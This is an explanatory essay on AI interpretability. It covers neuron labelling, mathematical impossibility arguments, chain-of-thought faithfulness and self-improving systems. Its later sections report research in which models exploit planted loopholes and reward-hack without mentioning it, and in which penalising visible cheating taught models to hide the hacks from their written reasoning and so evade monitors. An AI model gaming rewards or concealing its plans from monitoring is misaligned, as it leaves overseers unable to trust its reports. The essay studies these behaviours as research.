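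This is a fairly easy test, because a random passage is unlikely to have anything to do with the neuron's subject. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 10,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages in which the neuron does not fire. In 10,000 passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 500, while the neuron would fire strongly in only one.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its output with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable, but only where the neuron was firing strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

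They also found that the model predicted almost as well without most of its weak neuron activity. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many smaller networks called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. If the few strong neurons account for nearly all of the model's performance, people have less to explain.

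inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether this holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep its error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families that inneratom-ai compared in this way, though in one of them only 1.4-fold.

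The 7.8% also leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons, and that 12% would have been enough if Goodfire had ranked them all together. These results show that a larger model can rely on a smaller share of its neurons and still have far more for people to interpret, though they don't show that the neurons are impossible to interpret.

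Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they studied open models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron pushes that model towards the word "John" in contexts as different as the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

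This supports Cammarata's claim that neurons are less muddled than they look. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to that fact, so people can still interpret them, but only as a group.

### What 90% and 0.01% measure

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports the best-known reply to Cammarata, from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Hilton put the share of a top model's workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and thought the essay would make the public too optimistic about the field. His figure is an expert's rough judgement about whole models, whereas Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron directions he can label, so the two do not contradict each other as directly as they seem to.

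Both could be right. A label for each neuron is like a job title for each employee of a large bank. The titles may all be accurate, but they don't explain why the bank turned down a particular loan. Someone trying to explain that would also need to know who passed what to whom. Small errors also add up. If a computation has 20 steps in a row and the description of each step is right 90% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 12% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

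A very small percentage is also plausible if we judge the explanations by how good a model people could build from them alone. By that standard, the score would be 0.01% if the rebuilt model performed only as well as one trained with a ten-thousandth of the original's computing power. Bushnaq put the loss from a single sparse autoencoder at a factor of ten to a hundred or more, even before any explanation of how the features interact. Hilton may have meant a different standard, but by this one the estimate could be that low even if most neurons have sensible labels.

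Chris Potts, a Stanford University researcher, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Yet in 2025 he had written, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that the field's success stories were increasing fast. "Hunch" was a fairer description in October, before the companion paper came out in November with tests of whether the labels predict anything. His other point still stands, because better labels for neurons do not by themselves explain how the neurons work together.

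Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda's own work on modular addition sets a much higher standard, because researchers had a formula for the whole computation and could remove everything the formula left out without making the answers worse. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model. Cammarata himself says his finding is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

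If he is right about superposition, researchers can study a model's own neurons without first training another network to separate its features. That would remove one source of error and save a lot of work. It might also make models easier to check for faults. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

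*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that one of the field's original aims, beyond detecting familiar faults, was to anticipate problems that nobody had yet seen, including in future models. A description of a neuron based on ordinary text may fail on unusual text, just as KataGo's judgement of whether stones were safe failed on rings. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviours into the models, so they had a known answer to check against, which an auditor examining a new model does not have.

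## 2019 to 2026: mathematical arguments that full explanation is impossible

Nobody has fully explained a large language model, but people have only been trying for a few years. Since 2019, several authors have argued that mathematics rules out a full explanation of some AI systems, however good the tools become. Many of these arguments rely on a measure of complexity named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov.

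### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of characters is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string that repeats "ab" a million times has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. For a record of two million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that can output it. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity by at most a constant.

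Counting shows that some strings of bits cannot be output by any program shorter than the string itself. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven programs with fewer than three bits (one with no bits, two with one bit and four with two bits), and each program outputs at most one string. For longer strings, the same count shows that fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. The files people use are mostly exceptions, which is why compression software works.

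No program can calculate the complexity of every string. Finding a program that produces a string shows that the string's complexity is no higher than the program's length, but failing to find a shorter program does not prove that none exists. Gregory Chaitin also showed that every fixed set of axioms has a limit, and the axioms cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it.

### Yampolskiy's argument from incompressible strings

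In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes two claims about superintelligent systems working without restrictions. The first, unexplainability, is that some of their decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some of their decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He accepts that people can explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

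He gives the example of a neural network that decides on loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and all the weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation with only the two most important facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

Yampolskiy argues that this problem is sometimes unavoidable. He represents a decision by a whole number that encodes the model and its input. In his view, a useful explanation must be shorter than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as compressing the number without losing information, and some numbers can't be compressed. An AI could avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain, but he thinks it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one.

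The counting argument shows that incompressible numbers exist, but not that any trained model's decisions are among them, and there is good reason to think that some models' decisions are compressible. For example, a one-line program can reproduce a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113, which takes up about 87,000 bits. People can therefore describe the behaviour of a network that has learned to do all those sums correctly both exactly and briefly, however many weights it has.

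Even the weights may have low complexity. AlphaZero learned from the rules of the game and its own play. If engineers ran such a training program on a computer that always did the same steps in the same order, the program and its starting random number would be enough to reproduce every weight, so the complexity of the weights would be no more than the combined length of the two. But the training program wouldn't explain why AlphaZero gave up a queen, so low complexity doesn't make a system understandable either.

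Language models are a harder case, because a program that reproduced their weights would need to include or reconstruct the text they learned from. Their complexity may well be enormous, but because of Chaitin's limit, nobody can expect to prove this for a particular model with billions of weights.

Another problem with Yampolskiy's argument is that he requires an explanation to keep only what is relevant to the decision, but then compresses the entire model and its input. Suppose a lender adds up points for a hundred facts and approves applicants who reach 60. One applicant gets 5 points for her income and repayment record together, and the other 98 facts could add at most 50. Those two facts explain the refusal with complete accuracy, because she would have been refused whatever the other 98 were. But if she had scored 59 through small contributions from all hundred facts, no two of them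 would be enough to guarantee a refusal.

### Arguments from intelligence and from Gödel

Yampolskiy bases his argument for incomprehensibility mainly on the limits of human minds. Explanations can be too long for anyone to check, and some ideas might need an IQ above 250, which no person has scored. He compares people to simple machines that can't recognise patterns that more powerful machines can. But he concedes that people with infinite time could in theory follow the same computations as a superintelligent system. The limit is therefore practical, like Wiener's, though it could still prevent people from understanding the system if an explanation took a thousand years to read.

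He also uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He reasons that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He adds that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about.

That caveat weakens his argument more than he suggests. A network makes a decision through a finite series of multiplications and additions, and a record of them proves that this input leads to this output. It may be impossible to prove that the decision was right, but that is a question about the world or about mathematics, not about how the network works. Yampolskiy's own chess example has the same ambiguity. A proof that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves shows that the move was good, but not how the program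 found it.

### When a simpler explanation must be wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to a model's outputs for all possible inputs. It proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model for at least one input. If the explanation always agreed with the model, it would itself be a program for the model's behaviour, and it would be shorter than the shortest such program, which is a contradiction.

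The theorem is correct, but it establishes very little about any particular explanation. The single disagreement could be on a meaningless input that nobody will ever enter. The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest program for the behaviour, rather than with the network's file of weights, so it allows a one-line explanation of the adding network to be perfect.

Rao also argues that random functions, which give an unrelated yes or no for each input, are very hard to summarise. His counting shows that, for almost any such function, an explanation less than about 18% as long as the full table of answers must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. He also makes the much stronger claim that this holds for every explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be right. If a table has a million entries, someone could leave out the last thousand and answer "no"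 for those. The result would be nearly a thousand bits shorter and wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Trained networks also differ from random functions, because they are useful only when their answers are not random.

Rao also gives a method for describing any function whose output changes gradually. The method divides the possible inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells and 46 features need 10⁴⁶. This shows how long a grid description can get, but many functions have far shorter descriptions, such as a weighted sum of 46 features, which needs only 46 weights.

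### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to make explaining a system impossible, if explaining it means establishing what it will do. The theorem is about properties of what programs do, rather than how people write them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

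Suppose a checker could determine, for any given program, whether it will ever print the word "approve". We could take any program, silence its output, and add an instruction at the end to print "approve". The new program would print the word exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

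The theorem concerns methods that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out understanding a particular one. Anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is to print "decline" can see that it will never print "approve". The theorem means only that any method we use to check this program will fail on some others. Developers can also choose to build programs that their methods can check, much as Caruana and colleagues chose a model made of curves that doctors could read.

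A neural network processing one input is much simpler than a program in general. It performs a fixed number of calculations and always finishes. It also accepts only a finite number of inputs, since computers store numbers with limited precision, so in principle someone could find out everything it does by trying them all. In practice, there are too many to try. A picture of 30 by 32 dots, the size Pomerleau used for steering, has about 10²⁸⁹ versions even if each dot is only black or white. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem does not address.

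The theorem is more relevant to an AI model that writes and runs its own programs, because some of those programs may never finish. No checker could correctly predict the behaviour of every program such a model might write. People could still understand many of the programs it actually writes, or refuse to run any they could not check.

### Feature scores that can't answer the question

The most practical of the impossibility proofs concerns SHAP and similar ways of scoring features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) shows that these scores can badly mislead people about how changing a feature would change the output. For example, a positive score for income does not guarantee that a higher income would have raised the output further, though people often assume it does.

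Their theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the features do not interact, each gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, its average score is 50, and it gives an applicant 60. SHAP values must add up to the difference between her score and the average, so SHAP gives income +10. In one such model, her score would rise if she earned slightly more, while in another it would fall before rising again at higher incomes. SHAP gives +10 for both, so she can't tell from it whether a small pay rise would help.

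Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If a type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and differently elsewhere, any behaviour near her can occur with any score. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but weighted sums are not. For these flexible models, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. A rule that is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which more income hurts the applicant will be wrong at least 80% of the time for some model in which more income helps her.

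A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but that case might never arise in networks trained on real data. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended much on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These experiments make the result much more worrying for users than the proof alone.

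But the result applies to one family of methods and one kind of question, and we can answer the same questions directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. By the researchers' formula, each random change has at least a 40% chance of revealing this, so five tries would reveal it about 92% of the time. For ten features together, such as ten dots of a watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 tries would reveal it more than 90% of the time. A computer can run that many tries for most models, though the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

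Despite its title, the paper concludes by describing the goals of interpretability as "not impossible to achieve" and calls for methods designed for a precisely defined question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains another impossibility proof, which applies even to very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated, but also a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

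### Why the best circuit may be too hard to find

An explanation can exist and still take too long to find. In a network with 100 parts, about 10³⁰ subsets might be the circuit behind some behaviour. Checking them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much of that work a cleverer search could avoid. They defined many versions of the search mathematically and showed that many of them are intractable, even for simple kinds of network. This means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, assuming that certain problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. Many versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is good enough.

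Researchers usually prove this kind of result by translating a problem already known to be hard into the new one. One such hard problem is finding a large group of people in a social network who all know each other. If someone can build, for every social network, a neural network whose smallest circuit reveals such a group, then a fast way to find smallest circuits would also be a fast way to find these groups.

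The neural networks in such a proof are built to contain a hard puzzle, and the proof does not establish how common such puzzles are in networks that people train. Planning and chip design often involve problems that are equally hard in the worst case, yet engineers regularly solve large examples because real ones tend to have structure that makes them easier. Trained networks might have similar structure, as the adding network did, or they might not.

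People may not need the smallest circuit either. To explain one answer, a researcher could remove a network's parts one at a time, putting a part back if the answer changes. For a network with 1,000 parts, this takes 1,000 tests. The remaining parts give the same answer, though a smaller set might too. Adolfi and colleagues also identify some more modest searches that computers can do efficiently, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits automatically, with provable guarantees. On the usual assumptions, the hardness results do rule out a fast tool that reliably finds the best circuit in any network.

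### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

The most ambitious recent argument, from *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, May 2026), applies to every type of explanation. Suzuki and Wang argue that four things can't all be true: an AI system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and that explanation is completely faithful. Since people can rarely simplify the environment and will not accept poor performance or unreadable explanations, they conclude that people must give up complete faithfulness.

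They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of each output the model might give. They don't try to define interpretability. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember only so much. They then prove that, for any input,

−log₂ Q + b + 2 log₂(b + 1) ≥ C + c

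Here Q is the probability the model gives to the correct output, so −log₂ Q is its prediction loss in bits. The explanation is b bits long, and C is the Kolmogorov complexity of the correct output given the input. The constant c does not depend on the model, the input or the output. Apart from small terms, the loss plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the correct output.

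The proof turns the explanation into a program for the correct output. A computer can use a completely faithful explanation to calculate the probability the model gives each output, and then needs only a short code to pick out the correct one. More probable outputs get shorter codes, and an output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about 10 bits. The explanation and the code together produce the correct output, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

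Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's loss is 1,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, b + 2 log₂(b + 1) must be at least 9,000, so b must be at least about 8,974. At 7 bits per character, the explanation needs about 1,280 characters, or roughly 230 English words. But ordinary English is too repetitive to carry that much, and carries closer to 1 bit per character. An explanation in normal prose would therefore need about 9,000 characters and take around seven minutes to read.

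### How much the inequality rules out

Neither length is alarming, because the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it and an instruction to print it, so an output's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant. In the example, an output with a complexity of 10,000 bits must be at least about 1,430 characters long, so the minimum explanation is shorter than the output.

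The inequality requires almost nothing for short outputs. A decision to approve or refuse a loan takes one bit, and a pneumonia risk score takes perhaps ten. These are among the outputs people most want explained, and the theorem gives no reason why a complete explanation of them would have to be long.

The definition of a faithful explanation also leaves out why a model produces its outputs, which is what people usually want to know. If a model always answers a certain question with the same essay, a copy of the essay counts as a completely faithful explanation for that question because it specifies exactly what the model will produce, even though it gives no reason for the answer. The inequality therefore limits how briefly we can describe a model's outputs. A good account of the model's reasons might be shorter or longer than that limit.

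Suzuki and Wang point out that we could add the network's internal values to its output and apply the same reasoning. Even a one-bit loan decision would then come with a long record. But a computer can reproduce this record by running the network on the input, so the record's complexity is at most about that of the network. Nobody knows how much lower it might be.

Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of a whole model has to cover every input, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest explanation for any single input. This minimum hardly grows if the model can answer a billion questions instead of one. A real explanation of a chatbot would probably have to be far longer than any of its answers, but the minimum doesn't show that. They also calculate that even a small language model's weights can take up 56 billion bits, while someone reading day and night would get through about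 4 billion bits a year. This doesn't rule out an explanation much shorter than the weights.

A complex environment doesn't always make explanations long either. If the correct output is a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, the best possible model gives every sequence the same probability. Its loss of 10,000 bits satisfies the inequality by itself, and "all sequences are equally likely" is a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang answer that loss and complexity can also be far apart, which they prove using a single correct output that is long and incompressible. A model that predicts this output well must in effect contain it, and so must any faithful explanation of the model.

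Language is probably somewhere in between, because a question may have many acceptable answers but a good model also needs to know many facts. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of such an environment. They hypothesize that no short program could perform well in it, on the grounds that computers could not write good text until people built very large models. That seems plausible, but it rests on the history of engineering rather than on the theorem.

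Suzuki and Wang go further than their inequality when they write that industry and public institutions should assume that explanations of AI will always be unfaithful to some extent, and that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao similarly argues that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error together. Concentrating on the parts that matter is sensible practical advice, and it fits what researchers have managed so far. But Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave the limits on an explanation that is, say, 99% faithful to future work. Their inequality also would not excuse a lender who refused to explain a rejection, because the rejection is a one-word answer with almost no complexity for an explanation to match.

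## 2022 to 2026: models that correct their own reasoning and systems that change themselves

A language model can write a reason for refusing a loan as easily as it can write the refusal. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps first, and developers now train many of them to do so. The model often corrects a mistake partway through this text, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. The text looks like the explanation people have wanted from neural networks since Pomerleau's van swerved at a bridge. Whether it explains the model's answer depends on how the model learned to write this way and on whether the text matches what the network computes.

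### When a second look made answers worse

In 2023 language models were bad at correcting their own draft answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models a question, told them to review their answer and write feedback on it, and then asked again with the feedback attached, without ever telling them whether the first answer was right.

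| Model and type of question | First answer correct | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 maths questions, so its fall from 95.5% to 89% means 13 fewer correct answers. But accuracy fell in nearly every case, including when the researchers used more neutral wording, such as telling the model that its answer might be correct or incorrect.

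Reviewing its answers can make a model less accurate, because a review can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. If a model is initially right with probability a, and a review repairs a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability s, accuracy rises only when (1 − a) × f is greater than a × s. For GPT-4, where a was 0.955, a review would have to be more than 21 times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. Llama 2 needed a ratio of only about 1.6 and still got much worse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

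Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Letting copies of a model criticise one another did not help much either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%.

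### Training on answers that a program can check

The correct answers are not available when someone uses a model, but developers can use them in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to continue text, and instructed it to write its reasoning and then its answer, without telling it how to reason.

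For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests if the question was about programming. A solution earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Training then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

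Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and we ignore the reward for layout. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

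DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions in each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's.

The solutions also became much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. In one example, after some algebra on an equation with one square root inside another, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues report a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training. They had written the whole reward, which covered only the answer and the layout and did not specifically reward backtracking.

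### Where the backtracking came from

Models already showed some of this behaviour before this kind of training, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from. It wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some solutions, and in one it broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) tested a model that had not yet been trained in this way and found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of cases. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tracked models during their original training on text and found that they got steadily better at pointing out errors, and on one programming test also learned to correct them.

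Reinforcement learning could therefore build on backtracking that the model already did occasionally. If one of 16 solutions reaches the right answer because the model went back and fixed a mistake, training makes that kind of solution more common. The engineers did not have to think of backtracking, but the text the model first learned from probably contained many examples of it, written by people checking their work.

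Liu and colleagues also question whether longer solutions show deeper thought. The usual training formula divides a solution's advantage by its length. A wrong solution with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong solutions less strongly, which may explain some of the growth in length. When the researchers removed the division, the model's wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer. They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not necessarily more accurate when it reflected more.

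Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many models whose developers had released earlier versions. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began with models that hardly ever wrote the word, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. In one of those 17 runs, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, partly because the format of the questions had lowered the starting score, and the model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on", did not take its place.

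In a family of open models called OLMo-3, the word became more common before reinforcement learning, rising from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a stage of training on selected text that included examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it to a peak of 17. So reinforcement learning can make a model that already uses the word use it much more often, as seems to have happened at DeepSeek, but it rarely introduces the word.

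Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" and similar words indicate errors. They gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and checked whether such a word appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the words were a better indicator of wrong steps, but the model also wrote them more readily. The words therefore carry some information about errors, but their count is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

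### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

People can read a model's written reasoning without circuit-tracing tools, but the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Claude, for example, has described carrying the 1 in a sum that its network worked out differently. Researchers often test whether written reasoning is faithful by asking a question with and without a hint to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

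The details affect the result, because a model can also switch by chance. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. It uses only questions that the model gets right without help, and its hints suggest wrong answers. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to land on the suggested answer by guessing. The score is

(cases where the model switches and its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence) ÷ (all cases where the model switches)

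If 80 hints change the answer and the reasoning acknowledges 20 of them, the score is 25%.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this type in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 39% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the result as "well under 20%", which is true of some hints, but both averages are higher. Training with rewards for correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

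Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings with a planted loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases, even though nobody had penalised them for doing so.

These results show that written reasoning often leaves out something that affected the answer. They are weaker evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing things down. A model can copy a letter from the metadata without writing anything about it. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

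In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by making the hint a calculation. For example, the hint might give the answer as the remainder when 3 × 7 + 4 is divided by 4, with A standing for 0 and B for 1. The remainder is 1, so the hinted answer is B. A model that uses this hint usually has to do the arithmetic in its reasoning, where a reader can see it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models, using another model to check whether the reasoning showed the steps. It found the same result across models from different developers.

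Both sets of results can therefore be right. People who read a model's reasoning have a good chance of seeing a complicated plan that the model needs to work out in writing, but they can easily miss a simple influence, such as a professor's opinion or an applicant's postcode. Those trying to stop an AI system from carrying out a long attack may care most about the complicated plan, while a rejected loan applicant may care more about the postcode.

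A model may also write reasoning that it does not need. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer and called such reasoning "performative". According to Kou and colleagues, the same work found that changes of direction in the text tended to coincide with changes that probes could detect inside the network. Some backtracking therefore seems to reflect a real change in the network, even if much of the surrounding text is unnecessary.

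Even reasoning that is necessary for a model's answer can become hard to read, because a reward for correct answers does not favour plain language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly reduced the model's performance. Kou and colleagues also point to OpenAI's o3, which used more and more hard-to-read terms as its reinforcement learning continued.

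### Google's accidental penalty

Penalising a model when its written reasoning shows a plan to cheat can teach it to hide the plan instead of abandoning it. Either response avoids the penalty, but a model that hides its plan also keeps the reward it gets from cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty and found that the model went on cheating while its reasoning stopped revealing it.

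Google did something similar by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the written reasoning. Reward hacking means using shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

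| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure counts words, so it does not show that openly discussed hacks fell by 61%. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 89 mentioned and 11 silent. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have quadrupled. The word count may have fallen further because the model discussed each hack more briefly in its reasoning, or mentioned fewer hacks that it did not go on to use.

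In a comparable run, the model's reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it comes from two small runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

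Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training favoured solutions that avoided the penalty. The change was incomplete, since nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning at the end.

How easily a model can control what it writes in its reasoning also matters. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

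### SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

DeepSeek's engineers chose the questions and ran the training that changed the model's weights. In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT gave a model part of that job in SEAL, an experiment in self-correction that changes a model's weights.

One cycle starts with a passage of text that the model should learn. The model writes notes on the passage, such as a list of its implications, and the system trains a copy of the model on those notes. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does better than it did before training on the notes, further training makes the model more likely to write notes of that kind.

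The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before seeing the passages and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Notes that the model wrote without practice raised its score to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning which notes worked, it reached 47.0%, slightly better than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But when SEAL learned one passage after another, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

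A complete record of SEAL would include every set of notes, every test result and every version of the weights. People can read the notes to see what the model was supposed to learn and check it for errors. But the difference between two versions of the weights is another long list of numbers, no easier to read than the weights themselves. No one could tell from it which earlier fact the model was about to forget, so the researchers had to ask the old questions again to find out.

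### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a program that edits its own code

Computer code is easier to read than weights, so a system that improves itself by rewriting its code might be easier to understand. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built such a system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in May 2025. The name refers to a machine Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed earlier, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the new system tests its changes instead.

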